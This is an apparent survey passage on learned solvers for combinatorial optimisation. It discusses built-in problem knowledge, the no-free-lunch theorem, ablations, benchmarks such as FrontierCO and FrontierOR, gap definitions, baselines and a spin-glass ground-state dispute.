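The encoding of an instance can already contain a good deal of knowledge about how to solve the problem. ECO-DQN, a reinforcement-learning system for maximum cut, improves a complete solution by moving nodes between the two groups. Nath and Kuhnle (2024), in *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut*, point out that ECO-DQN describes each node by seven hand-made features. These include the change in the cut if the node switched groups and the number of steps since it last switched. Tabu search, a simple classical heuristic, uses the same two quantities to make the best available switch while excluding nodes that moved recently. ECO-DQN's network was therefore given the main inputs of a working heuristic before any training.

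Designers can also narrow the allowed actions beyond what the problem's rules require. In *GOAL*, Drakulic, Michel and Andreoli (2024) train a network to imitate classical solvers on routing, scheduling, packing and graph problems. The network's computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, so where a simple rule can pick out promising nodes, they apply it first and pass only those nodes to the network.

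Symmetries are easier to supply. In *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026) say one reason to use graph networks is that their results don't depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. Other symmetries are specific to one type of problem. Flipping or rotating a square map doesn't help when the input is a table of travel times that differ by direction, and AlphaTensor's designers built in symmetries of matrix multiplication.

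A shaped reward can also contain advice. For programs that improve a complete solution, Garmendia and colleagues define the reward of a step as the gain in the objective, and multiply a gain that comes t steps later by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In the path game, only the last of the three moves from {b, d} to {a, c, e} improves the objective, by 1. The first swap is therefore worth 1 with γ = 1 and 0.81 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0 it is worth nothing, so training does not reward the program for making it. Choosing γ requires a judgement about how long a search on this problem should continue without a gain to reach a later one.

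Many programs simplify the instance before passing it to the network. In the independent set problem, a node with exactly one neighbour always belongs to some largest independent set, because replacing its neighbour with it never makes the set smaller. A program can therefore pick that node and delete its neighbour. On the five-node path, this rule picks a and deletes b, which leaves c with one neighbour, then picks c and deletes d, which leaves only e. A program that applied the rule first would find a largest set on every path, however bad its network was.

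Finally, a method may use knowledge of the problem after its network has finished. Some travelling-salesman solvers use a network to produce a heatmap, which gives each possible leg a probability of belonging to the best tour. The most probable legs seldom form a tour, since they may form separate loops, or three may meet in one city. *HeatACO* (2026) describes the step that turns a heatmap into a tour as a substantial, separate algorithm, because it has to reject legs that the network wrongly rated highly and keep the tour valid. This step is often a tree search over exchanges like those of 2-opt. AlphaChip similarly leaves part of each chip layout to a hand-designed method.

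### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

The "no free lunch" theorem (Wolpert and Macready, 1997, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*) is commonly read to mean that even a general method must use some knowledge of the problem. The theorem concerns a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of possible costs. A problem is any function f that assigns a cost to each candidate. An algorithm tries one new candidate at a time and bases its choice only on the candidates it has already tried and their costs.

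In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of costs that algorithm a has found after m tries, and c is any measure of performance computed from that sequence. For any two algorithms a and b, any m and any value k,

Σ<sub>f</sub> δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ<sub>f</sub> δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

The sums run over all functions from X to Y, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which one algorithm's performance is exactly k. Since the counts agree for every k, the two algorithms have the same average performance if all problems are equally likely.

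Suppose there are three candidate tours, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. Any algorithm that tries two of the tours finds a good one in six of the eight problems. How it chooses the second tour makes no difference, because the first result carries no information about the other tours.

Suppose only two of the eight problems ever occur, one in which tours 1 and 2 are good and one in which tours 2 and 3 are good. An algorithm that starts with tour 2 always succeeds at once, and one that starts with tour 1 does so half the time. A later, sharper version of the theorem covers restricted sets of equally likely problems. All algorithms perform equally on such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the costs among the candidates always produces a problem in the set. The set in the example is not closed, because one shuffle makes tours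 1 and 3 good, and that problem never occurs.

Igel and Toussaint show that ordinary restrictions break this condition. One is a limit on how much the cost can differ between neighbouring solutions, if that limit is smaller than the range of costs the problems allow. Routing has such a limit. On a map one kilometre square, a 2-opt exchange replaces two legs of a tour and can change its length by at most 2.83 kilometres. But if 50 cities lie in one corner and 50 in the opposite corner, tours range from about 3 to about 141 kilometres. Shuffling those lengths among the tours would make some neighbouring tours differ by more than 2.83 kilometres, which is impossible on such a map.

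Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems practitioners face are certainly not all equally likely. Wolpert (2020) repeated in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating the assumption that all problems are equally likely. The theorem also ignores running time and doesn't cover methods that use the costs of partial solutions, as Concorde does when it discards whole groups of tours. A policy that takes the map as input before choosing a city uses information the theorem's algorithms don't have, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it either.

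One warning from the 1997 paper does carry over: structure in a class of problems is not by itself a reason to prefer one algorithm to another, because the algorithm has to fit that structure. Wolpert and Macready attribute the success of travelling-salesman heuristics to years of research that fitted the heuristics to the problems of interest. Training on instances is another way to achieve this fit, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it works better. But most learned solvers also contain problem knowledge added by hand, so their results alone don't show how much of the fit came from training.

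### Replacing the network with random numbers

Researchers usually find out how much a general method depends on knowledge of the problem by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the system and running it again. The most severe version replaces the network's output with random numbers. Böther and colleagues (2022) did this in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* to guided tree search, a popular method from 2018 for finding large independent sets. Its network rates how likely each node is to belong to a best set, and a search adds nodes in the order of their ratings while keeping other partial solutions to return to. The network learned from graphs labelled with solutions, not by reinforcement learning. The method also uses classical rules to simplify the graph beforehand, such as the one for nodes with a single neighbour, and a classical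 local search to improve the result.

Böther and colleagues rewrote the method and tested it in various configurations on artificial and real graphs. They found that random values could replace the network's ratings, and that the search's good solutions came from classical techniques such as simplifying the graph. They could not reproduce the original publication's results. Nath and Kuhnle, who review this work, stress that the classical techniques explain the good performance, especially on hard instances.

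Böther and colleagues also examined LwD, a solver trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network is used repeatedly to decide which nodes to include, exclude or leave for later. In this case, the network was responsible for the solver's competitive results. However, in their wider comparison, classical solvers often reached similar quality in less time.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the removed component. In *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances*, Fu, Qiu and Zha (2020) combined tree search with a heatmap from a network trained on solved instances. When they gave every leg the same probability instead, the tours became far worse, and they concluded that the heatmap was valuable. *Position: Rethinking Post-Hoc Search-Based Neural Approaches* (2024) later replaced the heatmap with SoftDist, which calculates each leg's probability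 from the distances between the cities. With the same tree search, SoftDist's tours were 1.44%, 2.20% and 3.13% longer than the reference tours for 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities, which was better than most of the learned solvers. The search needs guidance, as Fu and colleagues found, but a simple formula can provide it.

Search settings also complicate such comparisons, because *HeatACO* notes that users have to tune the tree search for each heatmap source and instance size. If researchers tune it for the network and then reuse those settings for the substitute, they may credit the network with an advantage that comes from the tuning. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) therefore tunes the search for its own substitute, a rule based on how often near-optimal tours join a city to its nearest neighbours.

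Nath and Kuhnle used a milder ablation on ECO-DQN. They kept only the two features it shares with tabu search and replaced the network with a linear regression. On 16 collections of graphs, the simplified program did better than ECO-DQN on seven, worse on four and equally well on five, and the average results never differed by more than 1.2% of the best-known cut. The features evidently account for most of ECO-DQN's performance. In the same study, S2V-DQN's network contributed more. It improved on a simple greedy choice of the next node in 15 of the 16 collections and tied in the other. On doughnut-shaped grids, it raised the average cut from 83.8% to 96.0% of the best known.

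Removing parts one at a time can also make useful parts look useless. If a network and a local search can each correct the same mistakes, removing either alone changes little. Testing the network both with and without the classical steps guards against this.

### One model for many problems

A method that needs some hand-supplied knowledge may still be worth using. For a new routing variant, someone has to specify which next stops are legal and how to score a route, but that takes far less work than designing a heuristic. Böther and colleagues found it easy to extend general methods to independent sets whose nodes have different weights. Since 2024, researchers have also trained single networks on many problems, hoping that a new problem will need little or no extra training.

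GOAL learned eight problems by imitating classical solvers' solutions to a million instances of each. Each problem has its own small input and output layers, and the rest of the network is shared. Its solutions were 0.12% to 4.13% worse than the solvers'. Drakulic and colleagues then adapted it to eight more problems, which took a few minutes with some solved examples or a couple of hours without any. Without solved examples, the program sampled 128 solutions to each instance and learned to imitate the best one if it was sufficiently better than the current policy's own. For comparable computing time, this gave better results than training a network from scratch.

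Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *URS*, did without the extra training. They used policy-gradient reinforcement learning to train one network on 128 million random 100-customer instances of 11 routing problems. They then tested it on 110 variants, including 99 that were not used in training. Earlier networks of this type had covered up to 48. On the 11 training problems, its solutions were 0.45% to 6.13% worse than those of the classical solvers used for reference. On the 32 new variants listed in the paper's main text, they ranged from 5.47% better to 26.31% worse. A learned solver can beat the reference solvers because they are heuristics with limited running time.

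URS still receives a fair amount of knowledge about the problem. Fourteen numbers describe each place, including its demand, prize, and opening and closing times, and five labels mark roles such as depot or delivery point. A separate table links pickups to their deliveries. A hand-written mask enforces the constraints. For time windows, it removes customers whom the vehicle would reach too late, so the network never receives the current time. Most of this only states the problem, but how it is stated affects the results. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five role labels, the average gap to the reference solvers rose from 4.17% to 5.43% on familiar problems and from 8.51% to 18.60% on 11 new ones.

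The new variants also differ less from the training problems than one might expect from their number, since all 110 draw on the same ten features, such as limited loads or time windows. Seven of these features occur in the training problems. Having several depots is not one of the seven, and every listed gap above 15% is for a variant with several depots.

Both studies also trained the same network on one problem at a time, which helps measure how much solution quality is lost by making the method general. The figures below show how much worse, in percent, the solutions were than the reference solver's.

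| Problem, 100 places | GOAL, eight problems | GOAL, one problem | URS, eleven problems | URS, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tours where distance depends on direction | 0.91 | 0.30 | 2.26 | 0.62 |
| Vehicles with limited loads | 3.16 | 2.34 | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| Limited loads and time windows | 3.82 | 2.61 | 6.13 | 4.50 |
| Orienteering | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

GOAL built one solution per instance, while URS kept the best solution from 8 or 128 versions of each instance, so the two systems' figures aren't comparable. Specialised networks beat the general one on all eight of GOAL's problems and on ten of URS's eleven. A company that solves the same problem every day would do better to train a network for that problem. The general network is more useful to someone whose constraints keep changing and who can accept routes several per cent longer than necessary.

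Neither system can handle every problem. GOAL works only on problems where a program can easily keep a solution valid while building it, and it needs too much computation beyond about a thousand nodes. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) tries to remove the special input layers as well, by fine-tuning one language model on seven problems described in ordinary language. Any labour saved must also be weighed against the labour of building the learned solver. Garmendia and colleagues judge that learned policies need more engineering and data than classical general-purpose heuristics, which are easier to prototype. They consider learned policies worthwhile when a user needs fast answers to many similar instances.

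## Choosing test problems that mean something

Most routing results so far come from tests on random maps, usually with 100 or fewer places scattered in a square. Such maps are easy to generate in any quantity, and a network trained on them is tested on more of the same kind. But a good score on random maps may be poor evidence of how a network will do on other maps. LEHD, a learned solver for tours and delivery routes, found tours 0.72% longer than the shortest on random maps of 1,000 cities. On well-known public maps its tours were on average 10% longer than the shortest, and on a harder set they were 77% longer.

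Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), who built LEHD, reported the 0.72% in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported the 10% and 77% in *FrontierCO*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups used different maps and defined the gap differently, and Feng and colleagues also had to score runs that returned no tour.

### Two definitions of the gap

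Suppose a solver returns a tour of length L and the best-known tour has length L*. Routing researchers usually define the gap as

(L − L*) / L*.

Feng and colleagues use the primal gap,

|L − L*| / max(L, L*),

which always lies between 0 and 1. A tour twice as long as the best known has a gap of 100% by the routing definition and 50% by the primal one. Small gaps hardly change, since 0.72% becomes 0.71%, but large ones change a lot. In a test by Luo and colleagues, POMO's delivery routes for 1,000 customers had an average routing gap of 129%. A single plan of that quality would have a primal gap of 56%.

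The choice of gap definition also affects averages. If a solver finds the shortest tour on nine maps and a tour ten times the shortest length on a tenth, its average gap is 90% by the routing definition and 9% by the primal one.

When a run produces no valid solution, neither fraction can be computed. Feng and colleagues count such a run as 100%, so a solver can't improve its average by failing on the hardest instances. But the average then mixes failures with the quality of valid solutions. LEHD's 77% on 19 maps could come from 19 valid tours, each more than four times the best-known length, or from 14 failures and five valid tours with a gap of 12%.

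*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports failures separately and compares quality only on instances that every solver completed. For one problem, planning the maintenance of a power grid, this left six of 15 instances. The quality comparison leaves out any instance that a solver failed to complete, so a reader needs the failure results too.

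The primal gap also makes a tour that beats the best known one look worse, unless someone updates the reference. A tour 5% shorter than the best known has a gap of −5% by the routing definition but +5% by the primal one.

Costs that no decision can change also distort both measures. Suppose a delivery plan includes £10,000 of fixed costs and needs at least £1,000 of fuel. A plan that wastes £200 of fuel has a routing gap of only 1.8%, although its fuel bill is 20% too high. In *The FrontierOR Challenge*, Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own score. When the aim is to minimise a positive cost, that score is L*/L, so a tour twice as long as the reference scores 0.5.

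### What makes an instance informative

Real locations are seldom spread evenly: customers cluster in towns, and the holes in a circuit board, another classic travelling-salesman problem, often lie in rows. If every test map is random, nobody can tell whether a network has learned about tours in general or only about random maps. When LEHD built tours city by city, without improving them afterwards, its average routing gap on random maps of 1,000 cities was 3.2%. On a public map of 1,002 cities, Feng and colleagues measured a primal gap of 17%. One map is a small sample, but it is almost the same size as the random maps, so size can't explain the difference.

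*MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of distribution shift on 179 kinds of instance with 100 places each. It tested POMO, a model trained by reinforcement learning on evenly spread places. On delivery instances like those in its training, POMO's routes were 0.9% shorter than those of LKH3, a strong classical heuristic, limited here to 100 trials. When the customers lay in stripes, POMO's routes were 8.3% longer than LKH3's. A change in vehicle capacity had an equally large effect.

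Yi and colleagues then changed how the network rescales its internal values, and again trained it by reinforcement learning on evenly spread places only. The gaps fell to 1.1% for stripes and 3.4% for changed capacities. On public delivery instances, the average gap to the best-known solutions fell from 11.8% to 7.9%. But the gap rose from 7.7% to 12.6% when delivery time windows had unfamiliar widths. Improving a network can evidently make it handle some shifts better and others worse. *SynthCharge* (2026), a generator for electric-vehicle routing, lets researchers vary such features deliberately and checks each instance for feasibility.

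Changing the size of the test problems can worsen results even more than changing their layout. Luo and colleagues ran POMO, trained on 100-city maps, on larger random maps. Its routing gap was 0.13% at 100 cities, 1.5% at 200, 22% at 500 and 41% at 1,000, so testing only at 100 cities would have missed the decline.

LEHD was also trained on 100-city maps but handled 1,000 cities much better. Luo and colleagues trained it by imitation, on a million maps that Concorde had solved, because reinforcement learning required too much computing for its larger network. They also trained one version with each method on 50-city maps, using equal computing budgets. On 1,000-city maps, the reinforcement learning version had a gap of 46% and the imitation version had a gap of 6.6%.

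A large instance isn't necessarily a hard one. The Steiner tree problem is to find the network with the smallest total edge weight that links certain nodes of a graph, passing through other nodes where that helps. The exact solver SCIP-Jack solves some instances with tens of thousands of nodes within minutes, but it can't solve most of a set of instances based on many-dimensional cubes in an hour, even though they have at most 4,096 nodes.

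A comparison reveals little if strong methods already solve every test instance. On random 100-city maps, the learned solvers that Luo and colleagues tested had optimality gaps as small as 0.0016%, and Concorde already finds the optimal tours. Solved instances are still useful because their known optima show exactly how far a new solver falls short. An informative benchmark therefore needs both solved and open instances.

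Published reference solutions let different research groups compare their results. Feng and colleagues point out that when each group generates its own test maps, even a different random seed or Python version changes the maps. References also go out of date. For the hard facility-location instances in FrontierCO, every published solution they found was worse than one from the commercial solver Gurobi, so they ran Gurobi for two hours to obtain new references. An ordinary solver could have appeared to set records if it had been compared with the old references.

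Even in recent benchmarks, some reference solutions are not known to be close to optimal. *FrontierOR* (Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the best solution Gurobi found in at most an hour, and Gurobi had not proved that solution optimal in 52% of the large instances. In those instances, the median gap between the solution and the proven bound on the optimum was 24.3%. A program that comes within 1% of such a solution may still be far from the optimum.

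A test measures performance on new instances only if nobody used those instances to build or select the solver. Lv and colleagues asked four coding agents, language models that write, run and revise code, to improve an expert travelling-salesman program. The agent built on GPT-6 Astra had the lowest average gap of the four on the 33 maps available during development (0.003%), but the highest on 21 new maps (0.073%). The new maps were also larger, and the two largest account for 79% of the 0.073% gap, so distribution shift probably explains more of the reversal than excessive tuning.

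Language models may also have seen public instances and their solutions in their training data, which could inflate their results. Kong and colleagues checked whether models had memorised the papers behind their test problems, and repeated the analysis without the suspect problems.

### FrontierCO

Feng and colleagues took FrontierCO's test instances from public libraries, competitions and research papers, and used random generators only for training and development data. The first version, which appeared in 2025 as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary Machine-Learning-Based Solvers for CO*, and the published version of 2026 both cover eight problems and 16 machine-learning solvers.

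Each problem has an easy set and a hard set. The easy instances were once challenging, but the best classical solvers now handle them, often coming within 1% of the optimum in an hour. The hard instances are still open or need a lot of computation, and include maps with up to 10 million cities. Besides routing, scheduling and Steiner trees, the problems include minimum dominating set, where the goal is to choose the fewest nodes such that every other node has a chosen neighbour. Facility location and the p-median problem both involve choosing where to open facilities with limited capacity, but in the p-median problem the number of facilities is fixed.

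Every solver had one hour per instance and one core of an AMD EPYC 7313 processor, and the neural solvers also had an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor. The three language-model methods, FunSearch, Self-Refine and ReEvo, used OpenAI's o4-mini, with no further training for the task, to write solver programs. Each revised its programs over 64 rounds and submitted the one that did best on the development instances.

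The figures below are average primal gaps in percent, with the easy set first and the hard set second. The last two columns give the best entrant on each set, chosen after the test, which makes both groups look better than they are.

| Problem | Classical solver | Its gap | Best neural solver | Best language-model program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | KaMIS | 1.51 / 2.65 | 6.29 / 5.24 | 1.30 / 4.02 |
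| Dominating set | Gurobi | 0.00 / 0.63 | 66.21 / 100 | 6.19 / 5.71 |
| Travelling salesman | LKH-3 | 0.03 / 2.89 | 2.51 / 21.34 | 5.65 / 32.00 |
| Vehicles with limited loads | HGS | 0.11 / 6.74 | 1.97 / 11.35 | 3.86 / 6.52 |
| Facility location | Gurobi | 0.00 / 0.01 | 3.22 / 55.35 | 7.31 / 7.41 |
| p-median | GB21-MH | 0.53 / 0.32 | 42.91 / 100 | 2.84 / 70.64 |
| Job-shop scheduling | CPLEX | 0.00 / 0.01 | 12.78 / 1.03 | 5.05 / 1.14 |
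| Steiner tree | SCIP-Jack | 0.00 / 0.50 | 14.00 / 13.10 | 8.29 / 5.82 |

No neural solver matched the classical solver on any of the 16 sets, but programs written by language models did on two. On the easy independent-set instances, Self-Refine's program had a gap of 1.30% and ReEvo's 1.44%, compared with 1.51% for KaMIS. On the hard delivery instances, FunSearch's program had a gap of 6.52%, compared with 6.74% for HGS. These margins are small relative to the variation between instances, and KaMIS typically stopped after about four minutes, whereas the programs used the full hour.

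The winning programs combined known techniques. The program from Self-Refine simplified the graph and solved small remainders exactly, while the one from FunSearch repeatedly disturbed and repaired its routes. In their slides on *FrontierCO*, Feng and colleagues attribute the gains largely to configuring existing heuristics better.

The neural solvers ran out of memory on four of the eight problems. DiffUCO and SDDS, which learned without solved examples, returned no solutions for the hard dominating-set instances, most of which have millions of nodes. On the hard p-median instances, all three neural solvers failed every time, and the language-model programs often failed too. LEHD could not complete a tour of 10 million cities in an hour because it evaluates its network once for every city it adds.

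Feng and colleagues also tested whether the networks contributed anything. On the easy travelling-salesman maps, 2-opt alone had a gap of 20.09%. DIFUSCO, which combines 2-opt with a network trained on solved maps, had a gap of 4.19%, and LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03%. On facility location, the open-source exact solver SCIP had a gap of 6.50%. Adding a network trained to imitate a slow but careful rule for splitting the set of solutions reduced the gap to 3.22%, compared with 0.00% for Gurobi. In both cases, the network made a weak method much better, but it was still far worse than the best one.

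### What FrontierCO says about reinforcement learning

Only a minority of the entrants learned by reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues identify tMDP and SORREL for facility location, MPGN for scheduling and one of their two Steiner-tree networks. DeepACO, for delivery routes, also used a policy gradient. (The letters RL in RLNN, an independent-set solver, stand for "regularised Langevin", a sampling method.)

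tMDP and SORREL choose how an exact solver splits the set of solutions. On the easy instances, their gaps were 3.54% and 3.46%, slightly worse than the imitation-trained network's 3.22%. On the hard ones, all three had exactly 55.35%, which suggests that the networks' choices had no effect there. The two Steiner-tree networks, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other on solved examples, also had identical results. A classical method turned their predictions into a tree, and it may have determined the outcome.

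DeepACO passes its routes to HGS for further improvement, yet its gaps were 4.42% and 27.69%, compared with 0.11% and 6.74% for HGS alone. MPGN did better on the hard scheduling instances, where its gap was 1.50% after about 70 seconds, while CPLEX took the full hour to reach 0.01%. But on the easy instances, MPGN's gap was 12.78%.

LEHD learns by imitation, but its results show best how the choice of test affects a headline figure. Feng and colleagues attribute the increase in its routing gap from 0.72% to 10% mainly to changes in the size and structure of the maps. Luo and colleagues had already reported a gap of 4.1% on 22 public maps with more than 1,000 cities, so readers of their paper had some warning. The two studies also differed in their selection of maps and their procedure for improving tours, either of which may explain part of the remaining difference.

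The learned solvers don't make up for their lower quality with speed. On a map of 18,512 cities, LKH-3 with fast settings reached a gap of 1.2% in five seconds. SIL, which learns from its own improved tours, took 41 seconds to reach 5.6%, and LEHD took 79 minutes to reach 30%.

Another experiment with Steiner trees suggests that an instance's structure is a separate difficulty. Feng and colleagues trained one network on instances with ordinary straight-line distances and another on instances without them. The first soon learned to predict which extra nodes belong in the tree, but the second made no progress. Routing shows a similar pattern. RRNCO, a recent solver trained by reinforcement learning, had a gap of 15.5% on 33 instances in which distance depends on the direction of travel, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3. None of these instances had more than 932 cities.

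### Newer benchmarks

Several groups published larger or stricter tests in 2026, but these evaluate programs written by language models rather than policies trained to solve instances. So they don't update FrontierCO's results for reinforcement learning.

FrontierOR has 180 problems from the research literature. Kong and colleagues count a run as a success if the program returns a valid solution within 1% of Gurobi's, at least as fast as Gurobi. Claude Fable 5, the best of 12 models, succeeded on 39% of the large instances when it wrote one program per problem. On the 50 hardest problems, the starting programs succeeded on 51% of new instances. After 20 rounds of revision, the best system reached 78% on new instances and 98% on those used for development, so part of the improvement didn't carry over to new instances.

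Wang, Hajek and colleagues are turning FrontierOR into a competition that starts in January 2027. The organisers will score entries on private instances, and the final will use new problems from outside the published benchmark.

The language-model results in FrontierCO are dated. The best language-model program there had a gap of 5.65% on the easy travelling-salesman maps. In tests by Lv and colleagues, the best program that a coding agent wrote from scratch had a routing gap of 0.40% on maps with 21,000 to 48,000 cities, although a well-configured expert program had a gap of 0.014%. For a scheduling problem in which every job visits the machines in the same order, three agents' programs beat the published reference solutions in 72% to 85% of runs.

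### When a narrow test is fair

A delivery company may never need to route 10 million cities. If its vans leave the same depot every morning with about 100 parcels for the same town, a solver that works only on those routes is enough. In the study by Yi and colleagues, for example, POMO outperformed the limited version of LKH3 on the kind of delivery instance it had trained on, but lost that advantage on most other kinds.

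FrontierCO partly tests what a user can expect from downloading a trained solver and applying it to unfamiliar instances. Feng and colleagues ran most of the routing and graph solvers with the parameters their designers had published, which often came from training on random instances of a fixed size. Training on instances like those in the test might have given much better results, at least where memory allowed.

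The company's argument does not justify testing on random points in a square, however, because its customers' homes aren't distributed that way. A test on random instances is fair if the process that generates them resembles the source of the real ones. For example, the company could draw addresses and parcel sizes from its past orders and check that the generated days look like real ones. The results would apply to that town and that number of parcels, and a competing classical method should get the same opportunity to be tuned to them.

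Evenly spread random maps are also a fair choice for a controlled experiment. Luo and colleagues could attribute POMO's decline to size because the maps differed in nothing else.

Even a narrow distribution changes over time, as customers move and orders peak before holidays. Randomly splitting past orders into training and test days hides these changes, because both sets contain days from every season. Training on orders up to June and testing on July and December would reveal them.

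## Choosing the rival method and counting the cost

Random play in the five-node path game finds the largest independent set in 7 games out of 15. Playing five random games and keeping the best result finds it about 96% of the time, because the chance that all five miss is (8/15)<sup>5</sup>, or about 4%. A trained policy that succeeds in 90% of single games therefore looks much better than one random game but worse than five. How good a learned solver looks depends on the baseline (the rival method researchers compare it with) and on how much computation each method may use.

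### Four rivals of rising strength

The weakest rival worth testing is random search, which tries many solutions without learning from them and keeps the best. If a learned method beats it using the same amount of computation, the learning helps. Researchers may skip this test because they expect to pass it, but work on neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, shows that they may not. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a program that used reinforcement learning to design neural networks and ran on hundreds of graphics processors. In 2018, other Google researchers compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method, giving both the same set of possible designs and the same amount of computation. The evolutionary method found good designs sooner, and the final accuracies were about equal. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random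 search, with early stopping for poor designs, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method that also used reinforcement learning.

The same problem arises in program search with language models. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, in which language models revise programs from an archive of earlier ones. They compared it with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. None of the methods trained the language models further. Asking for programs independently and keeping the best one did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts mean little. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these simple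 baselines did worse on the three kinds of task it tested.

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of search methods on 40 programming-contest problems. They gave each method the same unmodified language model and 600,000 tokens (fragments of text) per problem. Independent sampling scored 1,426 points, and their version of ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402. Revising one program at a time in response to its test results scored 1,560. Feedback therefore helped a lot, but ShinkaEvolve's archive gave no advantage over independent sampling.

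The next rival is a greedy rule, which takes the step that looks best at the moment and never undoes it. For independent sets, a good greedy rule picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) argues that, for tours, a persistent improvement over a greedy rule is evidence that a network has learned something about the structure of the whole solution. The argument holds only if the improvement doesn't come from search or later refinement. A policy that keeps the best of a thousand samples may beat a single greedy solution without having learned anything about that structure.

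Simulated annealing is stronger because it can undo its choices. It starts from any complete solution and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts every change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises the cost by Δ with probability

e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>,

where T is a number called the temperature. The program starts with a high temperature, lowers it gradually and keeps the best solution found.

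Suppose the program starts from {b, d} in the path game, where the cost is minus the number of chosen nodes. To reach {a, c, e}, it can remove b, add a, remove d, and then add c and e. Each removal raises the cost by 1. At T = 1 the program accepts 37% of proposed removals, and at T = 0.1 about one in 22,000. At high temperatures it accepts almost any change, and at low ones it behaves like a heuristic that accepts only improvements. If the temperature falls too fast, the program gets stuck in a mediocre solution. "Well-tuned" therefore means that someone has chosen the starting temperature, the cooling rate and the kind of change with about as much care as went into the network's settings.

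Annealing needs only a cost function and a way to change a solution, so beating it shows that training improves on what an easily built general method can do. Tabu search, described earlier, and parallel tempering are rivals of similar strength. Parallel tempering runs copies of a search at several temperatures and occasionally swaps their solutions.

The strongest rival is the best specialised solver, such as LKH-3 for tours. Its current users have a reason to switch only if the new method beats it. The best solver can differ between kinds of instance. *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem* (2025), which tests special-purpose hardware rather than a learned solver, starts from 37 heuristics. For each class of graph size and density, it selects the best-performing heuristic and reruns it under the new time limits. The best rival can also change after publication,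 as it did for some of AlphaTensor's records.

### The spin-glass dispute

A spin glass is a disordered magnet. In the usual model, each of N sites on a grid has a spin σ of +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbours i and j has a random coupling J<sub>ij</sub>. The energy is

H = −Σ J<sub>ij</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>j</sub>,

summed over neighbouring pairs. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one opposite spins, and usually no arrangement satisfies every pair. The ground state is the arrangement with the lowest energy. Finding it is NP-hard on three-dimensional grids, and the task is equivalent to a maximum cut problem with weighted lines.

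Fan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for spin glass ground states through deep reinforcement learning*, trained DIRAC on small random grids. Each action flips one spin, and the reward is the resulting fall in energy. A pass begins with all spins up, flips each spin once and returns the lowest-energy arrangement found along the way. To continue from that arrangement, the program redefines "up" at each site and changes the signs of the couplings to match. This leaves every energy the same, so the trained network can start again from "all up". Another version, DIRAC-SA, alternates these passes with simulated annealing.

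Fan and colleagues compared methods by the number of starts, each equivalent to one pass over all the spins. On 10 × 10 grids, parallel tempering needed 322,800 starts to find the ground state of every instance, and DIRAC needed 600. On nine types of larger grid, with 20,000 starts per method, DIRAC-SA found energies that were on average 0.79% lower than simulated annealing's.

No exact solver could check the larger results, but Boettcher (2023), in *Deep reinforced learning heuristic tested on spin-glass ground states*, found another way to do so. The average ground-state energy per spin approaches a limit as the grid grows, approximately as

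e<sub>N</sub> = e<sub>∞</sub> + A/N<sup>ω</sup>,

where A and ω are constants. Plotted against 1/N<sup>ω</sup>, correct averages should therefore fall on a straight line. Earlier results from parallel tempering and a genetic algorithm did so for three-dimensional grids with sides of up to 14. DIRAC-SA's results for sides of 10, 15 and 20 lay above the line, and the distance increased with size.

For a side of 10, DIRAC-SA reached an energy of −1.6906 per spin, better than the −1.6707 that Fan and colleagues obtained with parallel tempering. But an earlier study had reached −1.6981 with parallel tempering. Compared with that result, DIRAC-SA was 0.44% short and Fan and colleagues' parallel tempering was 1.6% short. Boettcher argued that errors approaching 1% make DIRAC useless for one of its proposed applications, which requires subtracting two almost equal ground-state energies. He also objected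 that the comparison left out strong heuristics such as genetic algorithms, though he credited DIRAC with gains over simple greedy methods.

In their reply to the comment, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2023) said that comparisons are meaningless without the number of starts. The earlier parallel-tempering study had used 32 million starts per instance, 1,600 times as many as theirs. With 650,000 starts, DIRAC-SA reached Boettcher's line for a side length of 10. They defended choosing parallel tempering by citing a study in which it did as well as genetic algorithms.

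The reply answers the objection for that size, but its new runs left out sides of 15 and 20, where the original results were further from the line. The comparison with 32 million starts is also weaker than it looks, because the earlier study may have used more starts than it needed.

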